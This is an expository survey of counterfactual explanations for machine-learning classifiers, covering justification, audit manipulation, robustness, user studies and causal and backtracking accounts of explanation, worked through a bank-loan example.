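| Data and classifier | Cases with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified | Counterfactuals found by the three methods that are justified, in high-risk cases |
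|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% | 93–100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94–98% |

The problem is real, but it looks larger in the first column than in the last. In the recidivism data, four cases in five have an unjustified counterfactual nearby, yet even in the high-risk cases the methods returned one at most 6 per cent of the time. The worst results come from the two simplest datasets. The iris row is also hard to interpret, because an average of 0.05 per cent leaves little room for cases above 25 per cent.

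Justification is also a weak requirement. The path connecting a counterfactual to the training data may cross regions with no data, so a justified counterfactual can still be implausible. With the bank's linear model, all approved inputs form one connected region, so a single correctly approved applicant in the training data justifies all of them, including someone with a salary of minus 100,000 and a balance of 65,000. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments in which adversarial examples seemed to meet their definition. If that holds up, a connection to the training data does not distinguish explanations from adversarial examples.

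### Building a model to pass an audit

A developer may also produce unhelpful counterfactuals deliberately. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack and colleagues (2021) showed that a developer can train a model whose counterfactuals look fair to an auditor, while one group has access to counterfactuals that require much smaller changes.

"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" describes neural networks trained to predict accurately and to give two groups counterfactuals that require changes of similar size to their original records. The training also made the changes much smaller for the favoured group after a particular small perturbation of the record. An auditor who runs the search on the original records finds no disparity, but a member of the favoured group who knows the perturbation can apply it first and then needs a far smaller change. In experiments on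 loan and violent-crime data, the perturbation reduced the size of the required changes by a factor of up to 20 for some groups. The manipulation worked against the method of Wachter and colleagues, a sparse version of it, a method guided by typical cases, and DiCE.

These methods can all stop at a local minimum, and a short calculation shows why that matters. By the triangle inequality,

cost(x) ≤ d(x, x + δ) + cost(x + δ)

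where cost is the distance to the nearest counterfactual and δ is the perturbation. Suppose the search finds a counterfactual for the loan applicant at a distance of 1.0. After a perturbation of 0.1, it finds one at a distance of 0.05. That input is at most 0.15 from the original record, so the first search missed something much nearer. The true minimum cannot fall sharply after a small perturbation, provided one measures both with the same distance. An auditor with the complete model could therefore guard against this manipulation with an exact search such as MACE, at least for models small enough to search exactly.

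Auditors without that access have weaker defences. Slack and colleagues suggest starting the search from random points, searching over fewer features, or using a smaller model. They demonstrated the attack on neural networks. They did not establish whether it works on decision trees, or whether it works when the developer does not know which search method the auditor will use.

### When circumstances change slightly

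Even an accurate explanation can fail soon after someone receives it. The nearest counterfactual usually lies on or just across the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary or in the person's figures can reverse the decision. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, groups the remedies by what changes: the model, the choice among equally good models, the way the person carries out the change, or the original input. Of the 35 methods it compares, 18 deal with a changed model.

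Suppose the bank retrains its model on new data, and the weight on the balance falls from 5 to 4.8. An applicant who returns with the balance of 30,000 that the old explanation named now scores 75,000 + 4.8 × 30,000 = 219,000, and the bank refuses again. Upadhyay and colleagues propose a remedy that alternates between two steps. The first finds the change to the model's weights, within a chosen bound, that does the most damage to the counterfactual. The second moves the counterfactual to withstand that change. If the weight on the balance can fall no lower than 4.8, the applicant needs a balance of 31,250. With the earlier scales of 20,000 for salary and 5,000 for balance, the distance to the counterfactual rises from 1.0 to 1.25.

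Developers can often train several models that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. A second model might compute 2 × salary + 2 × balance with the same threshold of 225,000. It also gives the applicant a score of 200,000, but raising the balance to 30,000 increases the score only to 210,000. One remedy joins all the models into a single network and uses integer programming to find an input that they all approve. Here the nearest such input has a salary of 84,375 and a balance of 28,125, at a distance of about 1.09. The added distance is small, but the explanation now changes both salary and balance instead of balance alone. For networks built from linear pieces, this search is NP-complete, so it can become very slow.

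People often can't make the exact change that an explanation recommends. For example, nobody can arrange a raise of exactly £5,342.04, a figure from the survey. If the applicant aims for a balance of $30,000 and is as likely to end up a little below as a little above, the bank refuses half the time. One method lets people choose what risk of failure to accept. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $500, a 5 per cent risk requires a target of about $30,820, which raises the distance to 1.16. An applicant who can add to their savings later might prefer the lower target despite the higher risk.

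Two people with nearly the same record may receive very different explanations. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues measure this by adding random noise to a record, computing a new counterfactual and calculating its distance from the old one. To reduce this shift, they accept only counterfactuals in regions where the data are dense. This cut the median shift from between 9 and 10 units to about 2 on wine data, but by only 4 to 14 per cent on breast-cancer data and handwritten digits. Because the method adds a constraint to the same minimization, its counterfactual can never be closer to the original record than the unconstrained one.

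Artelt and colleagues also prove that instability grows with the number of features. For a linear classifier with d features and independent noise of variance 1 in each, the expected squared distance between the two counterfactuals is d − 1. This is because moving a record to the nearest point on a flat boundary removes only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary. But the expected squared distance between the two records is d, so the counterfactuals are slightly closer together than the records. In this case, the growth comes from the noise and is not evidence of a flaw in the explanations.

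Real jumps occur when a person is about midway between two separate regions of approval, so that a tiny change to their record switches the nearest counterfactual from one region to the other. Jiang and colleagues report that no method that returns a single nearest counterfactual can always avoid this. One proposal is to return a set of counterfactuals that stays similar for similar people. A low shift doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because an explainer that described the same approved applicant to everyone would have no shift.

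For linear models, moving further past the boundary is enough to gain some of these kinds of robustness. The evidence is less clear for neural networks, where several robust methods have found nearer counterfactuals than ordinary methods did. This can only happen if the ordinary methods failed to find the nearest counterfactual, so these results do not show that robustness requires no extra distance.

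### Assumptions about the person

An explanation can withstand all four changes and still be of little use to the person who receives it. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) set out what must be true for such explanations to help. A change to a feature must correspond to a real action the person can take, which is far from certain when one feature affects another. The distribution of the training data must also be enough to put different features on a common scale.

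Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation assumes that how much a feature varies across people is the right scale for measuring changes to it. But how much people's incomes or savings vary is poor evidence of how hard it would be for a particular applicant to earn or save more.

Barocas and colleagues also point to the assumption that a feature matters only for the decision at hand. An applicant could reach the required balance by cancelling their health insurance, but a distance computed from loan files would not include that loss. Finally, they list the assumptions that the model is stable over time, is monotonic, and has only two outcomes. In a monotonic model, more of a favourable feature never hurts the applicant's chances. If the model is not monotonic, an applicant who is told to earn £55,000 and earns £55,100 could be refused. If the bank also sets an interest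 rate, there are more than two outcomes, and the smallest change that leads to approval may lead to a loan on the worst terms.

### Closest or plausible?

Much of this work favours plausible counterfactuals, even if they are further from the original input. But almost all of it evaluates explanations through measurements on models, and Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments on robustness in the studies they surveyed. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested closest and plausible counterfactuals on people and found the opposite of what they expected.

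Participants played a game called the Alien Zoo. Each started with ten aliens and fed them over 12 rounds, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew or shrank depending on the mixture. Growth increased with the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. After every second round, the players saw which choices would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw "plausible" ones, which the program took only from its decision tree's training data.

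Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 74 after checks for attention and effort, with 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group's packs grew faster, and the groups differed significantly in the last two rounds, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. Averaged over the whole game, the difference was not significant (p = 0.112), and group had a small effect on the course of learning (partial η² = 0.029).

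The group that played better was no better at identifying which plants mattered. On average, the closest group classified 2.85 of the five plants correctly and the plausible group 3.21. The difference was not significant, but only the plausible group did significantly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The groups rated the explanations as about equally helpful and usable. People who want a better outcome may therefore need different counterfactuals from people who want to understand the model, though 74 players are too few to establish that.

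Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people who know nothing about the domain find a small change more plausible, and that larger differences may be harder to take in. Plausibility was also unlikely to help in this study because the full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, and the training data were a sample from it. Meals outside the sample were therefore as plausible as those inside it, and the plausibility restriction mainly made the changes larger. In loan data, a combination may be missing because nobody could have it.

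Every change in the game was also possible, and no plant affected another. A bank's customers cannot become younger, and their savings may depend on their income. Unlike the players, who were feeding imaginary aliens, they also know roughly how salaries and savings go together, so an odd combination could mislead or annoy them. An experiment with realistic cases could test whether they would still learn more from the closest change.

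## What interventions contribute to a causal explanation

The more successful players of the Alien Zoo found changes that worked but learned little about why. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it would change under interventions on its causes.

### Woodward's account

According to Woodward, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y in some circumstances. The intervention does not have to be feasible, as long as it is clear what would happen if it occurred.

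*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) extends the loan example with a variable that predicts approval without causing it. People with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box at the bank, and their savings also get them approved, so every applicant with a box gets a loan. But if the bank gave a box to an applicant with 25,000 in savings and a salary of 75,000, it would still refuse the loan.

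To find out whether the balance affects the decision, someone could pay 5,000 dollars into an applicant's account and see what the bank does. Woodward sets four conditions for such a payment to be an intervention:

- The payment changes the balance.
- It overrides the balance's usual causes, so that the balance no longer depends on what the applicant earns and spends.
- It affects the decision only through the balance. A payment from the bank's director, who then telephones the loan officer, fails this condition.
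- It is independent of other causes of the decision. If the experimenter pays only people with high salaries, the salaries may explain the approvals.

Pearl's do-operator meets these conditions by construction, because it replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Woodward describes what an event in the world must be like to count as this kind of intervention.

Woodward thinks an explanation must do more than name a cause. In a passage that Beckers quotes, he requires it to answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" by showing how various changes to the cited factors would have affected the outcome. We can use the bank's scoring formula to answer such questions for every salary and balance, whereas the statement "A salary of 100,000 would have brought approval" answers just one of them.

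### Refused on two grounds

Suppose an applicant's file shows a recent default and a balance below the bank's minimum. The bank refuses anyone with either:

refusal := max(default, low balance)

Each variable is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false. The default and the low balance were each enough for the bank to refuse, so changing only one of them would not have changed the decision.

An exact search for the nearest approved input returns one with both changes, no default and a balance at the minimum. A search that may change only one feature finds no approved input, and a gradient-based search has no direction to follow, because neither change alone affects the output. The pair of changes correctly answers the applicant's question, but it doesn't show whether the default, the low balance, or only the two together caused the refusal.

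Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, by which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Neither ground passes it. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the test but allow other variables to change first. In a given structural causal model, with given background values, they call X = x an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
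2. There is a setting of some other variables, W, under which changing X would change the outcome.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would together be a cause of a forest fire.

The second condition also requires that, if X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs under the new setting of W, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. This excludes settings of W that interfere with the process that produced the outcome.

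To test whether the default is a cause, we set the low-balance variable to 0, meaning that the balance is not low. The bank still refuses with the default present but would not refuse without it, so the default is a cause. The low balance is also a cause by the same reasoning.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows the variables in W to be held only at their actual values. With the low balance held at 1, removing the default does not reverse the refusal. Reversing it requires removing both grounds, so the pair is the cause and each ground is only part of a cause. The pair is also what Amgoud and Cooper call a local necessary reason, but neither ground is one by itself. In this case, the nearest-input search picks out the same two features as the modified definition.

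Halpern changed the definition partly because the earlier versions classified too many things as causes. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink that nobody has poisoned. Under the earlier versions, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Under the modified definition, it is only part of a cause. But this case has the same logical form as the refusal, since the absence of poison and the antidote are each enough for survival. If someone thinks that each ground caused the refusal but the antidote did not cause the survival, they need something beyond the equations to distinguish the cases. Halpern suggests considering how normal the alternative situations are.

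The causes of a refusal also depend on the bank's procedure. Suppose a clerk looks for defaults first and reads the balance only if there are none. The bank refuses the same files as before, but the clerk never reads this applicant's balance. Halpern discusses the same structure using two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. To represent this in the loan case, we add a variable for refusal at each check. The second check refused nobody, so if we hold its variable at 0 and remove the default, the refusal disappears. Both definitions then count the default as a cause, but not the low balance.

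Adding variables can also turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. Suppose the model has three variables that record whether the bank refused because of the default only, the balance only, or both. If the two "only" variables are held at 0 and the default is removed, all three variables are 0 and the bank no longer refuses. The same reasoning applies to the balance, so each is a cause even on the modified definition. Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who includes these variables cares how the outcome came about.

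| How the bank decides | Causes, original definition | Causes, modified definition | Nearest approved input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either ground is enough | Each ground | The two grounds together | Changes both |
| The clerk reads the balance only if there is no default | The default | The default | Changes both |
| Either ground is enough, and the model records which ones applied | Each ground | Each ground | Changes both |
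| The bank refuses only if both grounds apply | Each ground | Each ground | Changes whichever is nearer |

The first three rows give the same decision for every file, so a search that uses only inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. There is also no neutral way to choose between the definitions. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition of actual cause is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

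An approval can also have more than one sufficient ground. Beckers describes an applicant with an income of 250,000 and an initial deposit of 50,000, which together give savings of 125,000. The income would be enough without any savings, but the deposit is enough at any income, so a counterfactual search restricted to income would return nothing. Beckers still counts the income of 250,000, rather than 200,000, as a cause, because 200,000 would not have been enough by itself. Knowing this is useful to an applicant who wants to change jobs and spend the savings.

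### What the listener already knows

A cause that the listener already knows about may explain nothing to them. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl therefore define an explanation relative to the set of situations that a person considers possible. The fact X = x explains an outcome to that person if

1. the outcome occurs in every situation they consider possible;
2. in each of these situations where X = x is true, it is enough to cause the outcome, in the sense that it contains an actual cause;
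3. no smaller part of X = x would do; and
4. X = x is true in some of the situations and false in others, so the person does not know it yet.

Suppose the applicant knows the bank's rule and has received the refusal, but hasn't seen the file. The file could show a default, a low balance, or both. "Your file shows a default" is then an explanation, and so is "your balance is below the minimum". If the applicant already knows about the default, only the balance can explain the refusal. Telling them about the balance is also more useful, since they might otherwise clear the default, reapply, and be refused again. If the bank refused people only when both grounds applied, the applicant could infer both from the refusal, which would leave nothing to explain.

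*Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) restates a later version of the definition of explanation, which requires only that some part of the explanation belong to a cause. Each ground can therefore explain the refusal, even though neither is a cause by itself under the modified definition of a cause.

People may also know the facts but not the rule that connects them. Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knows about his job learns nothing from being told about it, but may not know that asbestos fibres cause cancer. The explanation can then include that part of the causal model. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) treats uncertainty about the model like uncertainty about the facts, by adding a background variable whose value determines which model is correct.

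Most loan applicants know their salary and balance but not how the bank scores them. If the bank says, "With a balance of 30,000, we would have approved the loan", the applicant can rule out every scoring rule that would refuse the same application with that balance. "Your balance is 25,000" would only tell them what they already know. A user of an image classifier may know some of the inputs but not others. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a user knows that the arthropod in a picture has eight eyes and no stinger but is uncertain about the other variables behind the label "unknown", so the explanation has to come from those variables.

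Halpern and Pearl also allow explanations that hold only in most of the situations. Suppose Victoria has a tan, and the listener learns that she went to the Canary Islands. The holiday caused the tan if it was sunny there; otherwise, a tanning salon did. If the listener assigns a probability of 0.9 to sunny weather, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" would be a complete explanation.

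### The argument for a causal reading

Halpern and Pearl start from a causal model of the world, while a counterfactual search starts from a classifier. Woodward's account offers a short route from such a search to a causal explanation:

1. An explanation is causal if it cites something that would change the outcome under an intervention.
2. Setting a model's input to a new value is an intervention on that input.
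3. Some of these settings change the model's output.

A valid counterfactual explanation names such a setting, so it is a causal explanation of the output.

The second premise seems to hold by Woodward's conditions. Typing 30,000 into the balance field isolates a cause better than most experiments on people do, because it changes the field's value, overrides the figure the file would have supplied, affects the output only through that field, and is independent of what the other fields contain.

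Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar idea to settle a dispute about Shapley values. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. To compute each feature's share, one reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much revealing that feature changes the expected output. This requires an assumption about the features not yet revealed, whose values can be averaged either over people who share the revealed values or over everyone.

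Suppose half of all applicants have a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 30,000, and the other half have 50,000 and 10,000. A model returns the salary and ignores the balance. For someone in the first group, the prediction is 25,000 above the average of 75,000. Averaging over people with the same balance attributes half of this difference to the balance, because everyone with a balance of 30,000 has a salary of 100,000. Averaging over everyone attributes all of it to the salary. Janzing and colleagues conclude that averaging over everyone is right, because leaving out a feature should correspond to an intervention, not an observation. They add that this contradicts the theoretical justification of SHAP, a widely used software package, although SHAP does average over everyone as an approximation.

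*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes the step behind this conclusion, which is that an explanation of an algorithm can formally separate the algorithm's inputs from the features of the real world. The best reply is that people often want to know about those real features. The paper's method adds causal knowledge about them and separates each feature's direct contribution from its indirect one. In the loan example, a raise from 75,000 to 100,000 adds 25,000 to the score directly and 37,500 through higher savings. Explaining the scoring program requires only the direct contribution, but someone considering the effect of a raise needs both.

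### Is the dependence only mathematical?

One objection is that a classifier is a function, and functions don't cause their values. For example, 4373 is the sum of two squares, 62² + 23², because it is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but no intervention could change that remainder.

Halpern raises a related problem for the standard definition of explanation, which requires an explanation to be new to the listener. Mathematical facts hold in every causal model, so the definition treats everyone as already knowing them and rules them out as explanations.

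The best reply to the objection is that the bank's refusal of an applicant came from a particular run of a program. An entry in the computer's memory was one event, the score was a later one, and a different entry would have led to a different score, so this is an ordinary causal relation. Part of the explanation is still mathematical, though, because anyone with the model's weights could work out its output for any input without running the bank's computer.

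Halpern's solution is to let the listener consider impossible situations, such as one in which 4373 is not prime. The same idea applies to the law-school network. Someone who has all 941 of its weights on paper still doesn't know what grade it predicts for a given student. When they learn the prediction, they can rule out situations that were already impossible, though they had no practical way of knowing that. A counterfactual explanation can therefore give someone both mathematical and causal information.

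### One change and the pattern behind it

A second objection is that naming the changed feature doesn't explain much, even if that feature is a cause. For Woodward, an explanation should show how the outcome would vary across a range of changes, and one counterfactual covers only a single change. An applicant who is told that a balance of 30,000 would have been enough can't tell whether 29,000 would have been, or what would happen at a lower salary.

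How much this matters depends on what else the applicant knows. Suppose they know that the model is linear, and that the minimum for approval is a salary of 100,000 at the present balance or a balance of 30,000 at the present salary. These two points determine the whole decision boundary, salary + 5 × balance = 225,000, and so the decision for every file. With a neural network, the boundary could bend anywhere between the two points. More counterfactuals would help, but no number of them would reveal the whole boundary without some assumption about its shape. A defender of premise 1 can accept all this, because the premise concerns which explanations are causal, and a causal explanation can still give little information about the model.

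Beckers identifies another gap. Suppose the bank tells a prospective applicant that an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 are enough. This is correct if savings then grow to 40,000, giving a score of 250,000. But the applicant may conclude that such high savings are unnecessary, spend 20,000 of them, and be refused with a score of 150,000. Holding savings at a fixed amount would not repair the explanation, because it depends on savings continuing to follow from income and deposit. Beckers therefore wants explanations to list the variables that nobody may interfere with. This requirement adds to Woodward's account and makes explanations longer.

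### The output and the outcome in the world

Beckers's main objection concerns the conclusion, because a real raise would change the applicant's savings too. He distinguishes three readings of a counterfactual explanation, according to what stays fixed when a feature changes:

| Reading | What stays fixed | Salary needed by the applicant on 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The usual one, from Wachter and colleagues | All other features | 100,000 |
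| The usual one in work on causation | Nothing else | 85,000 |
| The general form | Whatever the explanation lists | Depends on the list |

On the second reading, a salary of 85,000 raises the balance to 28,000, and the score reaches 225,000. Beckers prefers the general form, with his list of protected variables added. The explanation with the smaller change is then that a salary of 85,000 would have been enough, given the initial deposit of 2,500, as long as savings still depend on salary as before. He proves that the readings coincide if no input affects another, an assumption he thinks rarely holds.

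The objection limits what a counterfactual explanation is about, but the explanation is still causal because changing an input reveals a cause of the model's output. The example with Shapley values counts against Beckers's view that measures of association are adequate for explaining a model's own behaviour. In that example, association gave half the credit to a balance that the model never uses.

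A model's output determines a real outcome only when it is used to make the decision. Suppose a network has learned to predict loan approval for everyone with a safety deposit box. If the bank uses the network only to forecast what loan officers will do, renting a box changes the forecast but not the decision. If the bank uses the network's output to decide, an applicant who rents a box gets the loan, but the box doesn't cause repayment in either case.

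### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

When nobody knows all the equations, one can ask how probable it is that a change would have made a difference. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, define two scores for this. Let x be the more favourable value of a feature X and x′ the less favourable one, and let k stand for whatever else is known about the person or group:

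necessity = P(refusal if X had been x′, given x, approval and k)

sufficiency = P(approval if X had been x, given x′, refusal and k)

The necessity score is the probability that an approved applicant would have been refused if a given attribute had been different, and the sufficiency score is the probability that a refused applicant would have been approved. In one example, Irrfan's loan was approved, and his credit history has a necessity score of 53 per cent, meaning that he would have had a 53 per cent chance of refusal with a worse history. Maeve was refused a loan, but she would have had a 28 per cent chance of approval if its purpose had been furniture.

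Under the equations for salary and savings, the bank approves anyone on a salary of 100,000 whose background term U₂ is at least −5,000, and anyone on 75,000 whose U₂ is at least 7,500. Suppose that, at either salary, 20 people in 100 have a U₂ below −5,000, 50 fall between the two thresholds, and 30 are at 7,500 or above. Of every 100 people on 100,000, the bank approves 80, and it would have refused 50 of those on 75,000, so the necessity score is 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. Of every 100 people on 75,000, the bank refuses 70, and it would have approved 50 of those on 100,000, so the sufficiency score is 50/70, or about 71 per cent.

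Records would show only the approval rates of 80 and 30 per cent. If the two groups are alike in U₂ and a raise never hurts an applicant, the difference of 50 percentage points is the share of people who would be approved with the higher salary but not the lower one, and the scores can be calculated from it. If a raise could hurt some applicants, that share could be between 50 and 70 per cent. Necessity would then lie between 62.5 and 87.5 per cent, and sufficiency between 71 and 100 per cent. Galhotra and colleagues work out when historical data can determine or bound such scores if we know which variables affect which but not the equations.

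The choice of k can greatly change the sufficiency score. Suppose the bank has refused 100 people with a default, and 60 of them also have a low balance. Clearing the default would get the other 40 approved, assuming it didn't change their balances, so its sufficiency score in this group is 40 per cent. For the applicant with both a default and a low balance, the score is zero once k includes the low balance. The 40 per cent figure is correct for the group, but it would mislead this applicant, who would still be refused after clearing the default.

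### Explanations that people choose to give

Both grounds for the refusal are true, so anyone explaining it has to choose which to mention. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues tested whether people choose the explanation that would best help the listener intervene.

An experiment recruited 590 people to play a game with two switches. The blue switch had an 80 per cent chance of turning on and the orange one a 20 per cent chance. Each participant played one round where a point depended on both switches turning on and another where either was enough. Some participants tried to win points, while others tried to avoid losing them. Participants first chose a switch to intervene on. Then, after a round in which both switches had turned on, a teammate asked why they had won or lost the point. The teammate was about to intervene on one switch and did not know how likely each was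 to turn on. The participant could cite either switch or answer that both explanations were equally good.

If both switches must be on to win and the teammate can turn one on for certain, turning on the orange switch gives an 80 per cent chance of winning, because the blue one will probably turn on anyway. Turning on the blue switch gives a 20 per cent chance. If either switch being on is enough to lose a point and the teammate can turn one off, the blue switch is the better choice, because the orange one will probably stay off. The refusal on two grounds resembles this second case. If the applicant's balance falls below the minimum most months and the default was a rare lapse, the balance is the more useful ground to mention.

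Explanations tended to point to the better switch, but participants chose "equally good" more often when they explained than when they intervened. Kirfel and colleagues account for this with a model in which speakers value both relevance and accuracy. An answer's relevance is the teammate's expected reward after hearing it. Because both switches had contributed equally to the result, only "equally good" earns a point for accuracy. The probability of choosing an answer is proportional to

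exp(β × (λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × accuracy))

The best fit has β = 3.51 and λ = 0.84, so the model gives relevance much more weight than accuracy. When winning requires both switches and the teammate can turn one on for certain, the model predicts that 53 per cent of people will cite the orange switch, 9 per cent the blue one, and 38 per cent neither in particular. Across all conditions, its predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for a model using only relevance and 0.47 for one using only accuracy.

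The experiment made the listener's goal and options unusually clear, and Kirfel and colleagues expect people to be less certain of these in everyday life. It also measured what speakers chose to mention, not whether their teammates did better as a result. Participants couldn't answer "because both switches turned on", though a nearest-input search gives this form of answer to the applicant with two grounds for refusal.

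## Three ways to suppose that a feature had been different

The truth of "With a balance of 29,200 dollars, you would have got the loan" can depend on why the balance would have been higher. A relative might have paid 4,200 dollars into the account, or the applicant might have earned more and saved part of it, in which case the file would also have shown a higher salary.

The savings law from Karimi and colleagues, balance := 0.3 × salary + U₂, is enough to distinguish these possibilities. The applicant earns 75,000, has 25,000 in the bank and needs a score of 225,000, where the score is salary + 5 × balance. The salary has no cause inside the model, so it equals its background term, U₁.

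### Pearl's three steps

Pearl computes an interventional counterfactual in three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the salary had been 85,000.

1. Abduction infers the background terms: U₁ is 75,000 and U₂ is 2,500.
2. Action replaces the equation for salary with salary := 85,000.
3. Prediction computes the rest: the balance is 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the score is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000.

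The bank approves the loan. An input change to the same salary leaves the balance at 25,000, so the score is 210,000 and the bank refuses. This could happen in the world only if the applicant got the raise and saved none of it, which would take a second intervention to hold the balance at 25,000.

Abduction makes the answer specific to this applicant. Another applicant who earns 75,000 but has only 20,000 in the bank has a U₂ of −2,500. The same raise would bring the balance to 23,000 and the score to 200,000, well short of approval.

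### Supposing that an effect had been different

Now suppose the balance had been 29,200. An intervention on the balance leaves the salary at 75,000, so the score is 75,000 + 146,000 = 221,000, the same as under the input change, and the bank refuses. Both the intervention and the input change describe the relative's gift.

A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background terms instead. It asks which values of U₁ and U₂ would have led to a balance of 29,200, so they must satisfy 0.3 × U₁ + U₂ = 29,200. Infinitely many pairs do, and choosing among them requires a measure of how far each is from the actual pair. One such measure squares the two changes after dividing them by 10,000 for salary and 3,000 for the background term:

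cost = (change in U₁ / 10,000)² + (change in U₂ / 3,000)²

| Source of the higher balance | Salary | U₂ | Cost | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background term only | 75,000 | 6,700 | 1.96 | 221,000 | Refused |
| Salary only | 89,000 | 2,500 | 1.96 | 235,000 | Approved |
| Both, at the lowest cost | 82,000 | 4,600 | 0.98 | 228,000 | Approved |

The cheapest pair splits the work equally. A salary 7,000 higher adds 2,100 to the balance, and the background term adds the other 2,100.

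For the salary of 85,000, backtracking agrees with the intervention. Only U₁ feeds into the salary, so U₁ rises to 85,000, U₂ stays at 2,500 and the score is again 225,000. The readings therefore divide differently over the two suppositions:

| Supposition | Input change | Intervention | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of 85,000 | 210,000, refused | 225,000, approved | 225,000, approved |
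| Balance of 29,200 | 221,000, refused | 221,000, refused | 228,000, approved |

### The backtracking conditional

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to evaluate counterfactuals by imagining a small violation of the laws or a different past. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, gave the second option a general definition for structural causal models. They add one ingredient to the equations and the distribution P(u) of the background terms: a backtracking conditional, P_B(u* given u). For each actual background u, it states how probable each alternative background u* is before anyone has observed anything. Together, they give a weight to every pair of worlds:

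P_B(u*, u) = P(u) × P_B(u* given u)

To find the probability that Y would have been y* if X had been x*, given the observed facts z, one keeps only the pairs (u, u*) in which u leads to z and u* leads to x*. The probability is the share of their total weight that belongs to pairs in which u* also leads to y*. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compute this in three steps that resemble Pearl's. Abduction covers the actual and counterfactual worlds together, the second step sums out the actual background u, and prediction uses the original equations.

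For the applicant, the conditional distribution could be normal, centred on the actual background, with standard deviations of 10,000 and 3,000. The most probable background is the pair in the table closest to the actual one, with a salary of 82,000. But the definition yields a whole distribution. Given a balance of 29,200, the salary has a mean of 82,000 and a standard deviation of about 7,070. The bank approves if the salary is at least 79,000, which has a probability of about 66 per cent, so "the bank would have approved the loan" describes only the most probable case.

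Von Kügelgen and colleagues list three properties that a conditional might reasonably have. The most probable counterfactual background should be the actual one, the conditional should treat the two worlds symmetrically, and the counterfactual value of each background term should depend only on that term's actual value. A conditional proportional to exp(−distance) can have all three.

Another choice, at one extreme, is to ignore what actually happened and draw the alternative background from the whole population. The counterfactual then becomes a question about association, about what share of people with a balance of 29,200 the bank approves, and is no longer about this applicant.

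Backtracking also gives no answer when the laws rule out the supposition. If everyone saved exactly 30 per cent and the equation had no background term, nobody on 75,000 could have 29,200 in the bank. An intervention can still set both values. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined approach that gives each equation a switch, so that a model can allow the equation to be overridden when the supposition would otherwise be impossible.

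### Computing the answer with neural networks

The definition requires sums over all possible backgrounds, which are impractical when one of the variables is a photograph. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, replace the sums with a search. Their method, DeepBC, takes the causal graph as known and trains a separate generative network for each equation. The networks can run backwards, at least approximately, so each observed case has a single background u. The program then looks for the nearest background u′ that makes the supposition true, by minimizing

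Σ wᵢ · ‖uᵢ′ − uᵢ‖² + λ · ‖F_S(u′) − x_S*‖²

Here x_S* contains the supposed values and F_S(u′) the values that the equations produce for those variables. The weights wᵢ determine how heavily a change in each background term is penalized. In each round, the program approximates the equations by linear ones, solves exactly for the minimum and uses that solution as the next starting point. About five rounds are usually enough. The applicant's equations are already linear, so one round gives 82,000 and 4,600, apart from the small shortfall that any finite λ leaves. Another version of DeepBC adds random noise to gradient steps and returns a sample of possible answers instead of the most probable one.

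The search over latent codes for images is a special case of DeepBC in which one code represents the whole image and a classifier is the only other equation. DeepBC adds the causal structure among the variables.

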